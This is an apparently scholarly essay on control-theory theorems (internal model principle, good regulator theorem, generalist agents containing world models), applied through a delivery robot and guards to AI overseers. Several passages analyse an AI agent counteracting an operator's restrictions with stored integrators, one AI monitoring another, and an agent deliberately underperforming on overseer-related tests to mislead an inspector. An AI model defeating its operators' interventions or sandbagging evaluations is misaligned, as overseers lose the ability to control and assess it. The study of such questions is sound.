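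The reply moves the argument from the proof to the assumptions, and the feedback condition is the least secure of them. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that many control strategies violate it. For example, a controller may have to keep an outcome within a margin around its target despite noise. It must keep reacting even inside the margin, so it doesn't run by itself even though every state it visits is good. An AI agent working to a deadline is in this position, since it can keep checking its progress without ever being late.

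The theorem also applies only to the states in E. It doesn't cover how the controller got the system there or whether it could bring the system back. In the worked example, the agent did this through the term −0.3x(t), which drops out once the error is zero. After that, p and the operator's wave stay synchronized, but the theorem doesn't require either to influence the other.

One could simplify the theorem by assuming that γ is one-to-one on E. Then almost nothing is left to prove, because a one-to-one copy of a system's states can always be given the system's law of motion. On this view, the principle is better seen as a definition of an internal model than as a discovery about controllers.

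Another approach is to treat the controller's rule as evidence about the rest of the system. Let π(x) be the controller state that the rule prescribes for the next step when the joint state is x. The next joint state must be one whose controller part is π(x). If there is only ever one such state, the rule determines the dynamics of the whole system. If there are several, it only narrows them down. This method applies to good and bad states alike, and it can measure how much one can infer about a controller's surroundings from its policy. But it doesn't require the controller to achieve anything, so it doesn't answer Conant and Ashby's question of whether a *successful* controller must have an informative rule.

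### A spring and a rock

Thobani's golf putter example showed how little the 1970 theorem requires of a "model". A putter fixed at one angle fails the internal model principle's stricter test, because its constant state can't match a changing environment one-to-one. Thobani argues that things nobody would call models can still pass it.

His first example is a bicycle's suspension spring. The spring is the controller, the height of the ground under the front wheel is the environment, and regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. He assumes that each change in the ground's height is half the previous one until the ground becomes flat. The spring's length depends one-to-one on the ground's height, so the spring's states follow the ground's states exactly, and the example meets all of Wonham's assumptions. Yet the spring only has information about the ground because the ground is pressing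 on it. It couldn't be used to predict the ground's next height if it were taken off the bicycle.

One could respond by requiring that the environment have no effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani answers that the scientists who cite the principle don't check whether this holds for the brain or for robots, and that his second example, a rock on a beach, meets even this stricter requirement.

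Waves reach the beach once an hour and alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed, where the rock stays. The rock also gives off radiation in a reliable pattern, so its physical state works as a clock. The wave is high when the rock is on the beach at an even hour or on the seabed at an odd hour. If we group those two states of the rock together, and the other two together, the rock alternates between the groups in step with the waves, with no further influence from them.

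The construction works for any object that contains a clock and bears a mark that depends on how the environment started. If the environment is deterministic, one can always group the object's states so that they match the environment's.

Thobani's explanation is that such groupings are easy to construct. To predict an arbitrary environment from an arbitrary rock, someone would need a way to recognise the groups without first looking at the environment, and in general there isn't one. In the beach example there is, because it is enough to know whether the hour is odd or even, but the rock still doesn't use the match. He proposes that something is a genuine model only if an agent or a person uses its variables to make predictions that help with some task.

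This objection defeats the general claim that any system meeting the principle's conditions has a model in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't affect the agent with the oscillator. The value p(t) predicts the operator's next push, the agent acts on that prediction, and an inspector who altered the value would see the schedule slip. So although the oscillator predicts only a wave, it passes Thobani's test as well as the principle's.

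### A Bayesian reading

In cognitive science, an internal model usually means something that supports beliefs that change with evidence. Baltieri and colleagues set out to connect this idea with the copy that control theorists call an internal model. They divide the world into a controller, a *plant* (the thing to be controlled), and an environment that produces disturbances and takes no input from the other two. The whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there, and from then on the controller runs by itself.

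From these assumptions they derive a model of the *full* system, meaning the environment, plant and controller together. To get the usual conclusion, that the controller models the environment alone, they must also assume that once regulation is perfect, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the full system. They consider this assumption strong and hard to motivate in practice. The agent with the stored sum satisfies it, because a constant push of 1 eventually comes with x = 0 and m = 1. An agent that also kept a clock running for some other purpose wouldn't, because the same push would occur with many clock readings.

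Their definition of a model is looser than Wonham's. The controller's states must form a simplified version of the system that changes consistently with the original, so many states of the system may correspond to one state of the controller. They accept that this allows trivial cases, in which the controller's state reveals nothing about the rest. They also note that such a model is a relation that a designer or analyst describes from outside, and need not be a separate mechanism in the controller.

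In the Bayesian reading, Virgo and colleagues reverse this relation and attribute beliefs to the controller. The controller's belief is the set of system states that correspond to its present state. For example, a guard might walk a round with four stages while a robot's timer alternates between states A and B. If A always coincides with stage 1 or 3, and B with stage 2 or 4, then in state A the robot "believes" that the guard is at stage 1 or 3, and one step later that he is at stage 2 or 4. Baltieri and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed in this way always change as a consistent reasoner's would.

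The reasoner is very limited. Its beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and two different beliefs never overlap. Observations don't change its beliefs, because the controller is running by itself. If the guard stopped for coffee, the timer would still switch to B. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control theorists' notion is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view, and treat it as a special case of a more general one.

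They also discuss Wonham's description of the environment as a "convenient fiction" that a designer uses to specify the disturbances a controller must cancel. On the Bayesian reading, the modelled environment only has to be consistent with how the controller's states change, and need not resemble what is physically there. For example, the robot's timer is equally consistent with a guard on a four-stage round and a motor that turns a lock.

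### One AI tracking another

Writers on AI safety have used the principle to describe overseers as well as systems that resist them. In the overseer case, the controller is a friendly AI whose workings people can interpret, and the environment is a more powerful AI whose workings they can't. The friendly AI observes the powerful one, and the writers hope its states will come to simulate the powerful AI's states, so that people can study the simulation instead.

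The feedback condition here requires that whenever two states of the powerful AI look the same to the friendly AI, their successors also look the same. This condition is easy to violate. Suppose the powerful AI cycles through planning, computing and resting, and the friendly AI can see only whether the powerful one is busy. Planning and computing both look busy, but the next observation is "busy" after planning and "resting" after computing. The current observation therefore doesn't determine the next one, so the friendly AI can't run by itself using only that observation.

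If the feedback and observability conditions both hold for all the powerful AI's states, then every state must produce a different observation, so a single observation is enough to identify the state. The friendly AI would need as many states as the powerful AI. These requirements remove most of what makes it hard to oversee a more capable system. The powerful AI also follows a fixed law that the friendly AI doesn't affect, so it can't respond to being watched.

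### An operator who adapts

That last restriction is also the main difficulty in applying the principle to an AI that resists people. None of the works above applies the principle to human overseers, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their assumptions.

The principle applies well to an operator who interferes on a fixed timetable. An agent that cancels every disturbance of that kind, observes only its own delay, and keeps succeeding when conditions change slightly must contain a copy of the timetable's dynamics. That copy is a model of the disturbance, which is the second grade.

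Most operators watch what happens and adjust. Let the operator want the job to stay two hours behind schedule, so that reviewers can keep up with its output. She tightens the restriction when the delay is under two hours and relaxes it when the delay is over:

d(t+1) = d(t) + 0.1(2 − x(t)).

When the agent has the stored sum m, the delay settles at 1 hour, halfway between the two targets, so neither side gets what it wants. The restriction and the agent's extra work each grow by 0.1 hours at every step until one side runs out of servers or gives up.

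The agent can still win this contest without a model of the operator. It needs a second stored number, v, which records how fast the push is growing:

m(t+1) = m(t) + v(t) + 0.1x(t),
v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.02x(t).

Now the delay goes to 0 and v settles at 0.2, the rate at which she tightens the restriction when the job is on schedule. Her rule responds to the delay, but once the agent holds the delay at 0, her response is a steady climb, like a slowly worsening fault. The agent needs a copy of that climb but no information about the rule behind it. This fits the abstract version of the theorem, which puts both sides into the single map α and so allows an operator who reacts. The theorem yields a copy of how the whole system moves while the agent is succeeding, which may include very little of what she would do otherwise.

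The result depends on her keeping to one rule. After seeing that a tighter restriction has no effect, a person would probably try something else, such as closing the account or asking a colleague to stop the job. No fixed generator can produce these moves in advance, because each one depends on what the agent has done and how she interprets it. The principle then gives no reason to expect that the agent will contain a copy of her or that it will succeed. An operator who always moves last, as in the server example, can defeat the agent without changing her method. She can set d = 2 − x − u at every step, and the job will be two hours late whatever the agent has stored.

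## A regulator that must remember for later use

Under the internal model principle, a controller needs a memory because its error vanishes and no new information reaches it. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth gives another reason, that information may arrive before it is clear what the regulator will need it for. Wentworth changes the 1970 set-up in three steps. After the first two, the regulator still only has to behave as if it used a model, but the third requires it to store information.

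### An observation in place of the state

In the 1970 proof, the regulator's action depends directly on the system's state S. Wentworth gives the regulator an observation X instead. If X always determines S, the old proof still works and its conclusion is less trivial. The regulator receives X, but its action depends only on S, so it ignores any other information in X.

As before, the delivery robot takes 4 minutes by the main door, 6 by the back corridor and 10 if it has to turn back. Four guards share the evening shift and are equally likely to be on duty. Ana and Ben lock the main door on odd days of the month, Carl and Dina on even days. X is the name on the duty roster, and S is the schedule, "odd" or "even". An optimal robot without needless variation acts the same whether Ana or Ben is on duty.

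Such a robot is equivalent to one that works out the schedule from the name, discards the name and then picks a route, but it need not contain the schedule. If the robot can see both the roster and the date when it sets off, its program could be a table of eight routes, one for each combination of guard and kind of day. The table gives the same routes as reasoning about schedules would, without storing a schedule.

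### Utility in place of entropy

Wentworth next replaces entropy with expected utility. After an observation x, the expected utility of an action r is

Σₛ P(s|x) Σ_z P(z|r,s) u(z).

The observation affects which actions are best only through the *posterior*, P(s|x), which is the probability of each state given what the regulator has observed. Two observations with the same posterior have the same best actions, so the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action based on the posterior alone.

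This also covers incomplete knowledge. Suppose the guards sometimes swap shifts, so that Ana's name means only a 90% chance that the main door is locked on odd days. On an odd day, trying that door then takes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 minutes on average, and the robot should use the corridor. Any other clue that gave the same 90% chance would lead to the same choice.

Wentworth wasn't sure whether the result also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy. A regulator that maximises expected utility can choose its best response to each observation separately, but for one that minimises entropy, the best response to one observation can depend on its responses to others. For example, if the robot is bound to be late after half of its observations, it gets the lowest entropy by being late after the other half too.

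Harwood settled the question in 2025 with *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which uses a concavity argument to show that randomising after an observation can't beat the best deterministic rule. A similar argument covers two observations with the same posterior. If the regulator responded to them differently, with different results, then which one it saw would act like a coin toss, and it could lower the entropy by responding to both in the same way. The action therefore depends only on the posterior, as it does with expected utility. Harwood's proof also allows outcomes that are partly random given the state and the action, so it covers the coin tosses that Wentworth used to build a purpose into the entropy criterion.

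Harwood points out that his theorem concerns behaviour, not structure. Any internal arrangement that produces the right actions satisfies it, including the table of eight entries. When a commenter asked for a practical example, Harwood answered that the theorem describes a toy model, and that he had wanted to resolve the point left open in Wentworth's post.

### A memory and a later task

In Wentworth's last change, the regulator receives information at two different times. It observes X, stores a memory M and loses access to X. Later it receives another input, Y, and uses M and Y to choose its action. Y also affects which outcome follows from each state S and action, so it in effect selects the task. Y is independent of X and S. To save storage, the regulator must keep as little information in M as possible without lowering the expected utility.

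Suppose the roster hangs beside the robot's charger, and the robot learns the date only from the delivery slip at the loading bay. If the guards never swap shifts, the robot's best plan is as follows.

| Name on the roster | Odd day | Even day |
|---|---|---|
| Ana or Ben | back corridor | main door |
| Carl or Dina | main door | back corridor |

Identifying one of four equally likely guards takes 2 bits, but the robot needs only the schedule, which takes 1 bit. With the schedule, its trips average 5 minutes if odd and even days are equally common. Without it, the robot's best option is to use the corridor every day, which takes 6 minutes. Trying the main door every day would average 7 minutes.

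### The proof

The theorem's conclusion is that a minimal memory carries exactly the posterior on S. In symbols, for any two observations x and x′,

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

The result requires a rich enough set of later tasks. Whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, the best actions must differ for at least one value of Y that has nonzero probability.

Call the rule that gives an action for each value of Y a *plan*. The proof assumes that each observation has a single best plan. After an observation x, the expected utility of a plan is

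Σ_y P(y) Σₛ P(s|x) U(plan(y), s, y),

where U is the average utility of taking the planned action in state s when the later input is y. Here too, x enters only through P(s|x), so observations with the same posterior have the same best plan. By the richness condition, observations with different posteriors have different best plans.

When the regulator acts, it has only M and Y. Two observations that leave the same memory therefore lead to the same plan. If their posteriors differed, that plan would be wrong for at least one of them, and the regulator wouldn't be optimal. So observations with different posteriors must leave different memories.

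The other direction holds because the regulator stores as little as possible. Suppose two observations had the same posterior but left different memories. Both would lead to the same plan, so the regulator could merge the two memories and store less without changing any action. A minimal memory must therefore be the same after both observations, which completes the proof.

In the robot's case, the odd schedule is certain given Ana's or Ben's name, and the even schedule is certain given Carl's or Dina's, so M has two values.

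### How varied the later tasks must be

Richness is a demanding condition. Suppose the guards swap shifts again, and given the name on the roster, let p be the probability that the guard on duty locks the door on odd days. Trying the main door takes 4 + 6p minutes on average on an odd day and 10 − 6p on an even day, while the corridor takes 6. If p is above 2/3, the robot should follow the top row of the table, and if p is below 1/3, the bottom row. In between, it should always use the corridor. If p is 90% when the roster says Ana and 70% when it says Ben, the posteriors differ but the plan is the same, so a minimal memory doesn't distinguish between the two names.

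Suppose the delivery slip also gives the corridor's current travel time, c minutes, which depends on how crowded it is. On an even day the main door is the better choice if c is more than 4/p, which is about 4.4 minutes for Ana and 5.7 for Ben. When the corridor takes 5 minutes, the robot should try the main door after reading Ana's name and use the corridor after reading Ben's, so its memory must now distinguish Ana from Ben. If c could take any value above 4, the memory would have to determine p exactly.

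In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a similar result for agents that bet on future observations. The best choice in an even-odds bet depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half, so it need not reveal the probability itself, but choices across a range of known odds do. In the robot's case, the corridor's travel time plays the role of the odds.

If the corridor always takes 4 minutes, the robot can use it every day without remembering anything. The sets of best actions still differ, because after Carl's name on an odd day the main door is just as good, while after Ana's only the corridor will do. But the corridor is in both sets. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that one shared action may work whenever the sets of near-optimal actions overlap. So when actions can tie, richness has to mean that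 in some later task the two cases have no best action in common.

Whether the robot must remember who is on duty also depends on the utility. If it only has to arrive within 8 minutes, the 6-minute corridor is always good enough, so again it doesn't need to remember.

### Dropping the other conditions

Besides a rich set of tasks, Wentworth requires that the information arrive at more than one time, that storing it carry a penalty, and that the regulator be optimal.

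If the roster and the date arrive together, the eight-entry table is enough and the robot stores nothing between readings. If it learns the date before it reads the roster, it can store just the route for that day. Over a month, each guard leads to each route about equally often, so someone who saw the stored route but not the date would learn nothing about the guard.

If the robot isn't penalized for using more memory, it can store the guard's name, or a photograph of the whole roster, and deliver just as quickly. Its memory then determines the posterior but also contains additional information. An inspector who finds a name in the robot's memory therefore can't conclude that the robot needed it.

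Optimality is the least realistic condition. A robot that never reads the roster takes 6 minutes instead of an average of 5, which its owner might accept. Wentworth's proof doesn't cover such a robot, but the two papers from 2026 extend the argument to agents that are nearly optimal.

Nayebi measures an agent's *regret*, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but some event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. An agent whose memory merges the histories must bet in the same way after both. Over such pairs, its average regret is at least

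½ × 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

For example, suppose the main door is open on even days with probability 0.9 after Ana's name and 0.1 after Carl's. Then γ is 0.4, and a robot that has merged the two names has an average regret of at least 0.44, because it wins half its bets when it could have won nine in ten. Any robot with a lower regret on these bets must store something that distinguishes Ana from Carl. If only a fraction of the test cases are of this kind, the bound shrinks in proportion.

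Yamin and colleagues study agents that face several hidden environments and have to infer from their own history which one they are in. Suppose two environments call for different actions in the same state, and every wrong action there loses at least g more than the right one. If the agent is certain to reach that state and later losses are not discounted, an agent whose average loss is below g/2 in both environments must have a memory that differs between them. On an odd day, the robot loses 4 minutes by trying a locked main door and 2 by avoiding an open one. So g is 2, and a robot that loses less than 1 minute on average under each schedule must remember something about the schedule. The actual threshold in this example is slightly higher, because the best a robot without memory can do is limit its average loss to 1 minute 20 seconds under each schedule, by trying the main door a third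 of the time.

### What the memory contains

*Natural Abstraction* (2023) disputes Wentworth's claim that M itself stores the posterior, arguing that M only sorts observations into classes. Suppose each name on the roster implies slightly different odds in a second building than in the first, but no two names in the second building imply the same odds. With a rich enough set of tasks, a minimal memory separates all four names in both buildings, so the same memories can go with different posteriors. The probabilities must still affect the robot's choices, but they can be built into the policy, the rule that turns a memory into an action. On this account, the memory and the policy together contain the posterior.

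The objection seems right, and it matters for inspection because an inspector who finds the robot's single bit must also know the rule that uses it. The same bit could store a description of the guard ("this guard locks on odd days") or an instruction about the route ("use the corridor on odd days"). Another robot could swap 0 and 1 and work just as well. Nayebi shows that minimal memories with vanishing regret on the same tasks must agree up to such relabelling.

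*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* goes further and treats the whole result as an obvious corollary of the minimal map theorem, which says that the posterior is the smallest summary of X that keeps all its information about S. It argues that a regulator needs to model only what affects its utility. If the regulator can compute the value of each choice efficiently, a model of the environment seems less important. Wentworth replied that he fully endorsed this view of the original theorem and somewhat endorsed it for his own version.

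Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) places the result in a wider research programme. A *selection theorem* infers something about a system's structure from the behaviour it was selected for, whether by natural selection, machine learning or economic competition. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021) reads the repaired theorem as a selection theorem, under which a process that selects for high utility and small memories will produce systems that contain a probabilistic model of the world. But the theorem assumes that the system has a separate memory between its early and late inputs. It gives a reason to call that memory a model, without showing that a selected system must have a separate memory.

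### Trained neural networks

Commenters on Wentworth's post discussed what the theorem implies for neural networks. On one reading, X is the training data, M is the trained network's weights, and Y is a new input, such as an image to classify. New inputs are essential because a network that only ever received its training examples could store their answers.

One commenter concluded that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use models of their environments, but doubted that real training meets the richness condition. The data may not be varied enough for every difference in beliefs to call for different behaviour, and even if they are, the network may take a long time to learn from all of them. The commenter therefore proposed the weaker claim that, as training continues, the network increasingly stores the information that has mattered to its performance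 so far.

Wentworth called this outline basically correct. He added that anyone applying the theorem to a particular network would first have to decide which parts count as the system, the memory, the inputs and the outcome, and that the answer varies with the architecture.

The weaker claim is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The proof assumes an optimal regulator with minimal memory, and training guarantees neither. A large network may have room for much more information than it needs, so the pressure to discard useless information can be weak. Harwood, replying to a comment on his own version, says the theorem doesn't cover how a regulator learns its behaviour. Nayebi's bound doesn't assume optimality, but it needs a condition similar to richness: the evaluation must include enough bets that are not close to even, with some events likely and others unlikely. Otherwise an agent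 could score well by always betting the same way.

Another commenter suggested using the argument in reverse to find a model inside an agent. An inspector would look for the parts of the agent's internal state that persist over time, since anything the agent needs to remember must be among them. In the robot, the inspector would find the stored bit.

### When memory must distinguish overseers

Yamin and colleagues call two environments equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both, for every goal and in every state. The agent can treat such environments as interchangeable, even if they differ in other ways. The same holds for overseers. Ana and Ben may have different reasons for locking the door, but the robot's memory has to distinguish Ana from Ben only if some later situation calls for different actions.

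This situation does not have to involve resistance. If the robot also has to greet the guard by name, it needs both bits, even if it never tries to get around a locked door.

The state S can also include how a guard reacts to the robot. Suppose the guards never swap shifts, and the robot can ask the guard to open a locked door, which takes 1 minute. Ana and Carl agree to such requests, while Ben and Dina refuse. When Ana or Carl is on duty, the robot should go to the main door every day and, if it is locked, ask the guard to open it. When Ben or Dina is on duty, it should follow the earlier table. A minimal memory now has three values (Ana or Carl, Ben, and Dina) and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The robot has to remember whether the guard opens the door on request, but it can forget which days Ana and Carl lock it.

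This memory belongs to the third grade, a model of the overseer's behaviour, because it includes how the guard will respond to the robot's actions. Ana's and Carl's reasons matter only if they lead to different behaviour later. Suppose Carl would refuse requests under a ban on evening deliveries but Ana would not, and the robot learns only at the loading bay whether the ban is in force. The robot must then distinguish all four guards, which takes 2 bits. Even so, it can store a number from 1 to 4 and follow a rule that gives the right route for each number, without representing what any guard believes or wants.

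## Agents that can pursue many goals

Wentworth's regulator must remember what it observed because it doesn't yet know its task. Richens and colleagues also vary the task, but they study the agent's whole policy. They prove that if an agent is competent at enough different goals, its policy alone determines how likely each action is to lead to each result. If an overseer is part of the agent's environment, those results include what the overseer does. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which a policy does contain one, in the sense that it determines these probabilities.

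### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. The *transition probability* P(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, which makes the environment *stationary*. It is also *communicating*, meaning that for any two states, some sequence of actions can lead from the first to the second.

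A simple goal is a set of acceptable states or actions together with a time, which can be now, the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals in a fixed order, and its *depth* is the number of simple goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

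An agent has *failure rate* δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.02 must succeed at least 78.4% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, but they assume nothing about its training or architecture.

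### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose that whenever the delivery robot leaves by the front gate, the guard at the camera locks the doors with probability p. An inspector wants to find p from the robot's choices alone. She gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left now and then find the doors locked after at most k of ten departures by the gate, or turn right now and then find them locked after more than k. The turn doesn't affect the guard and only commits the robot to one of the two alternatives, so a competent robot turns towards the more likely one.

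If p is 0.3, the guard locks the doors at most twice in ten departures with probability 0.38, and at most three times with probability 0.65. The best robot therefore turns right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. The inspector raises k from 0 until the robot switches at 3, then divides 3 by the ten departures to get an estimate of 0.3 for p. The robot would switch at the same k for any p between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 departures, that range narrows to 0.296–0.306.

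The inspector needs to know only the robot's first move for each goal, so the robot never has to make the departures. She can recover all the transition probabilities from the policy by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but not by much. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the less likely alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at any k from 2 to 4. With δ = 0.02, it still has to switch at 3.

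### The error bound

Let X be the number of times the result occurs in m attempts, and let k* be the value at which the agent switches. Since the agent chose "at most k*", its failure rate implies that P(X ≤ k*) is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Its choice one step earlier implies the same lower bound for P(X ≥ k*). So k* can't lie far out in either tail of X's distribution.

The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits how far. It implies that X lies t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. Together with the limits on k*, this gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The standard deviation of X is √(mP(1 − P)), and m attempts require a goal of depth n = 2m + 1. The estimate P̂ = k*/m therefore satisfies

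|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a depth of n = 51 and a failure rate of δ = 0.02, there are 25 attempts, and the bound is about 0.10 when P is 0.5. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would have the same bound at a depth of 491. The theorem can therefore cover agents that fail most of the time, whereas Conant and Ashby's result covers only optimal regulators.

One could object that the inspector's goals really test forecasting. A robot that does well on them is good at judging how often the guard locks the doors, so the premise already contains part of the conclusion. This objection seems right about the proof, which uses only about n either-or goals for each transition. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also suffice, but leave identifying them to future work.

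### Immediate goals and single goals

The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1. To find out whether this is just a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues studied *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the state right after their next action. They proved that even an optimal myopic policy gives no bound on any single transition probability.

For a myopic goal, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. Suppose the robot's goal is to find the doors unlocked at the next step, and it leaves by the side hatch. This choice is optimal if the guard locks the doors only after departures by the gate. It is also optimal if he always locks them or never does, because then every action has the same effect. The choice is therefore consistent with any probability, from 0 to 1, that he locks the doors after a departure by the gate. Nayebi connects this case with the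 constant policies that trivialise the good regulator theorem, since such policies can suffice for immediate control.

The myopic policy still reveals that the hatch is no worse than the gate. Similarly, an optimal policy for one long-term goal contains some information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) puts the amount at N log M bits, where N is the number of states and M the number of actions available in each. That is as many bits as it takes to write down one action for every state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the full model has 2,000 transition probabilities. An agent that resists interference in pursuit of a single goal may therefore reveal little about how its overseer behaves.

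### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of random behaviour from 500 to 10,000 steps long. For each length they trained ten agents on different records, then used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

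With a maximum goal depth of 10, the average error was 0.171 for agents trained on the shortest records and 0.066 for those trained on the longest. The errors were 0.155 and 0.031 at a depth of 200, and the same at 600. The remaining error probably reflects the agents' own mistakes about the environment, since deeper goals can reveal only what an agent acts on. Agents with more training could also handle deeper goals. The average error fell roughly with the square root of the depth at which an agent's average failure rate was still 0.04.

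All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the extraction still worked. This suggests that good average performance may be enough. However, each agent was model-based, meaning it estimated the transition probabilities from its record and planned with those estimates. The extraction procedure didn't have access to them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent has and uses, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

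### Encoded in the policy

A policy can encode a world model that the agent never uses to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows. For example, a robot could work from a huge table that lists a move for every goal and history. The table would not contain the number 0.3, but the inspector could still calculate it from the entries.

This limits what she could find by looking inside the robot. The policy encodes p across its responses to many goals, and an ordinary delivery may use none of this information. If she probed a neural network's activations during one, she might find nothing about the guard, even though she could recover p by querying the same network with the right goals.

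One weakness of queries is that they depend on the agent's competence. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent is not competent at a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct a false model under which its policy would look competent. Without an outside check, the inspector may recover a model that only makes the agent's behaviour look competent. If a robot wrongly believes that the guard has retired, and chooses sensibly given that belief, its answers would yield a model of an environment without a guard. A variant of Richens and colleagues' theorem covers this case. If an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

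The inspector also has to know which goal the agent is pursuing. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a model with a goal. A robot that avoids the gate may expect the guard to react, or its goal may include staying off the ramp. The inspector can set the goals herself, but this solves the problem only if the robot tries to achieve them. If it deliberately did badly on goals involving its overseer, she would form a false model of what it could predict.

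### Changed environments and causes

Richens and colleagues vary the goal and keep the environment fixed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) varies the environment instead. Its agent observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a utility. Beforehand, the environment may change through *local interventions*, which alter a variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing its value.

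Richens and Everitt proved that in almost all such tasks, the optimal decisions under every mixture of these changes determine a causal model. The model consists of the joint probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility, and a graph of which variable influences which. As in the 2025 proof, they look for a switch, here by varying the proportions in which two changes are mixed until the best decision changes. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its regret, as long as the regret is small.

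Suppose a lamp above the main door is lit whenever the door is locked, which happens on a quarter of evenings. The lock may switch on the lamp, or the guard may lock the door when he sees the lamp lit. On ordinary evenings, a robot that takes the corridor whenever the lamp is lit does equally well in both cases. Now suppose a cleaner switches on the lamp by hand, and the robot knows it. If the lock controls the lamp, the light no longer indicates whether the door is locked, and the robot should try the main door, which takes 5.5 minutes on average against 6 for the corridor. If the guard responds to the lamp, he will lock the door, so the robot should take the corridor. To choose correctly after such changes, the robot needs information about whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp prompts the guard to lock the door.

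The transition probabilities don't supply this information, because they can be the same regardless of the direction of influence. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

Applying the 2024 theorem to overseers is an inference, but it comes closer than the later theorem to implying the fourth grade of model, a model of the overseer's mind. The building manager's instructions to the guard are a variable that could change, and a robot that adapted correctly to every such change would have information about how those instructions affect what the guard does. But Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, which is true of a guard who locks up on a schedule but not of one who watches the robot and reacts.

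### Randomised policies, partial views and narrower goals

The 2025 theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. A randomising agent turns left with some probability, and the inspector looks for the k at which left becomes likelier than right. With m attempts, the error is at most

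√(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent can always get at least half the best possible chance of success by tossing a coin for every either-or choice, and nothing can be learned from those choices. For 25 attempts and δ = 0.02, the bound at P = 0.5 rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

Cifuentes calls the result for partial observation counterintuitive because it holds even if all states look alike to the agent. The result holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first move, an agent can wander at random and is certain to complete the attempts eventually, though it may never know it has. It needs the transition probability only to choose its first move. If the goals were about what the agent observes, an agent that sees the same thing in every state could be optimal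 without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking longer might also make the theorem false.

An overseer may work out of sight, for example by copying an agent's logs. If the agent never observes any consequence of the copying, goals about its observations give it no need to predict when the overseer will do it.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The robot chooses between finding the doors locked r times in a row, with probability p^r, and finding them open s times in a row, with probability (1 − p)^s. When p is 0.3 and r is 1, the robot prefers the locked doors once s reaches 4, because 0.3 is less than 0.7³ (0.34) but greater than 0.7⁴ (0.24). This switch alone shows that p is between 0.28 and 0.32. The error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than under the original bound. These results make the theorem harder to dismiss as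 one about agents that can do everything.

Nayebi relaxes the condition in another way, requiring a low failure rate only on average over the test goals. The guarantee then bounds only the average error in the recovered probabilities. If an overseer were involved in 20 of the 2,000 transitions in an environment like the experimental one, an agent could be wrong by 0.5 about the probability of each of those 20, and the average error would rise by only 0.005.

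### An overseer in the environment

None of these works applies its theorem to people who interfere with an agent, so what follows is inference. If a robot is competent at the inspector's goals, its policy contains enough information to work out how likely the guard is to lock the doors after each of the robot's actions. That information is a model of the overseer's behaviour (the third grade), which need not include his reasons.

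The robot has to be competent at goals that involve the guard. If all its tasks take it through the hatch, it may do them perfectly with a policy that contains no information about what happens at the gate. Skill at many other goals doesn't help, because the proof requires a separate set of goals for each transition.

Competence at these goals also doesn't require resistance. The goal of eventually reaching the office has no deadline, so a robot can wait if the guard always unlocks the doors by morning. An obedient robot with the same range of skills would have the same information in its policy.

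### Rare interventions

Most overseers seldom intervene. The table shows both error bounds for goals of depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.02.

| True probability | Bound for a deterministic agent | Bound for a randomising agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.083 |
| 0.001 | 0.0064 | 0.067 |

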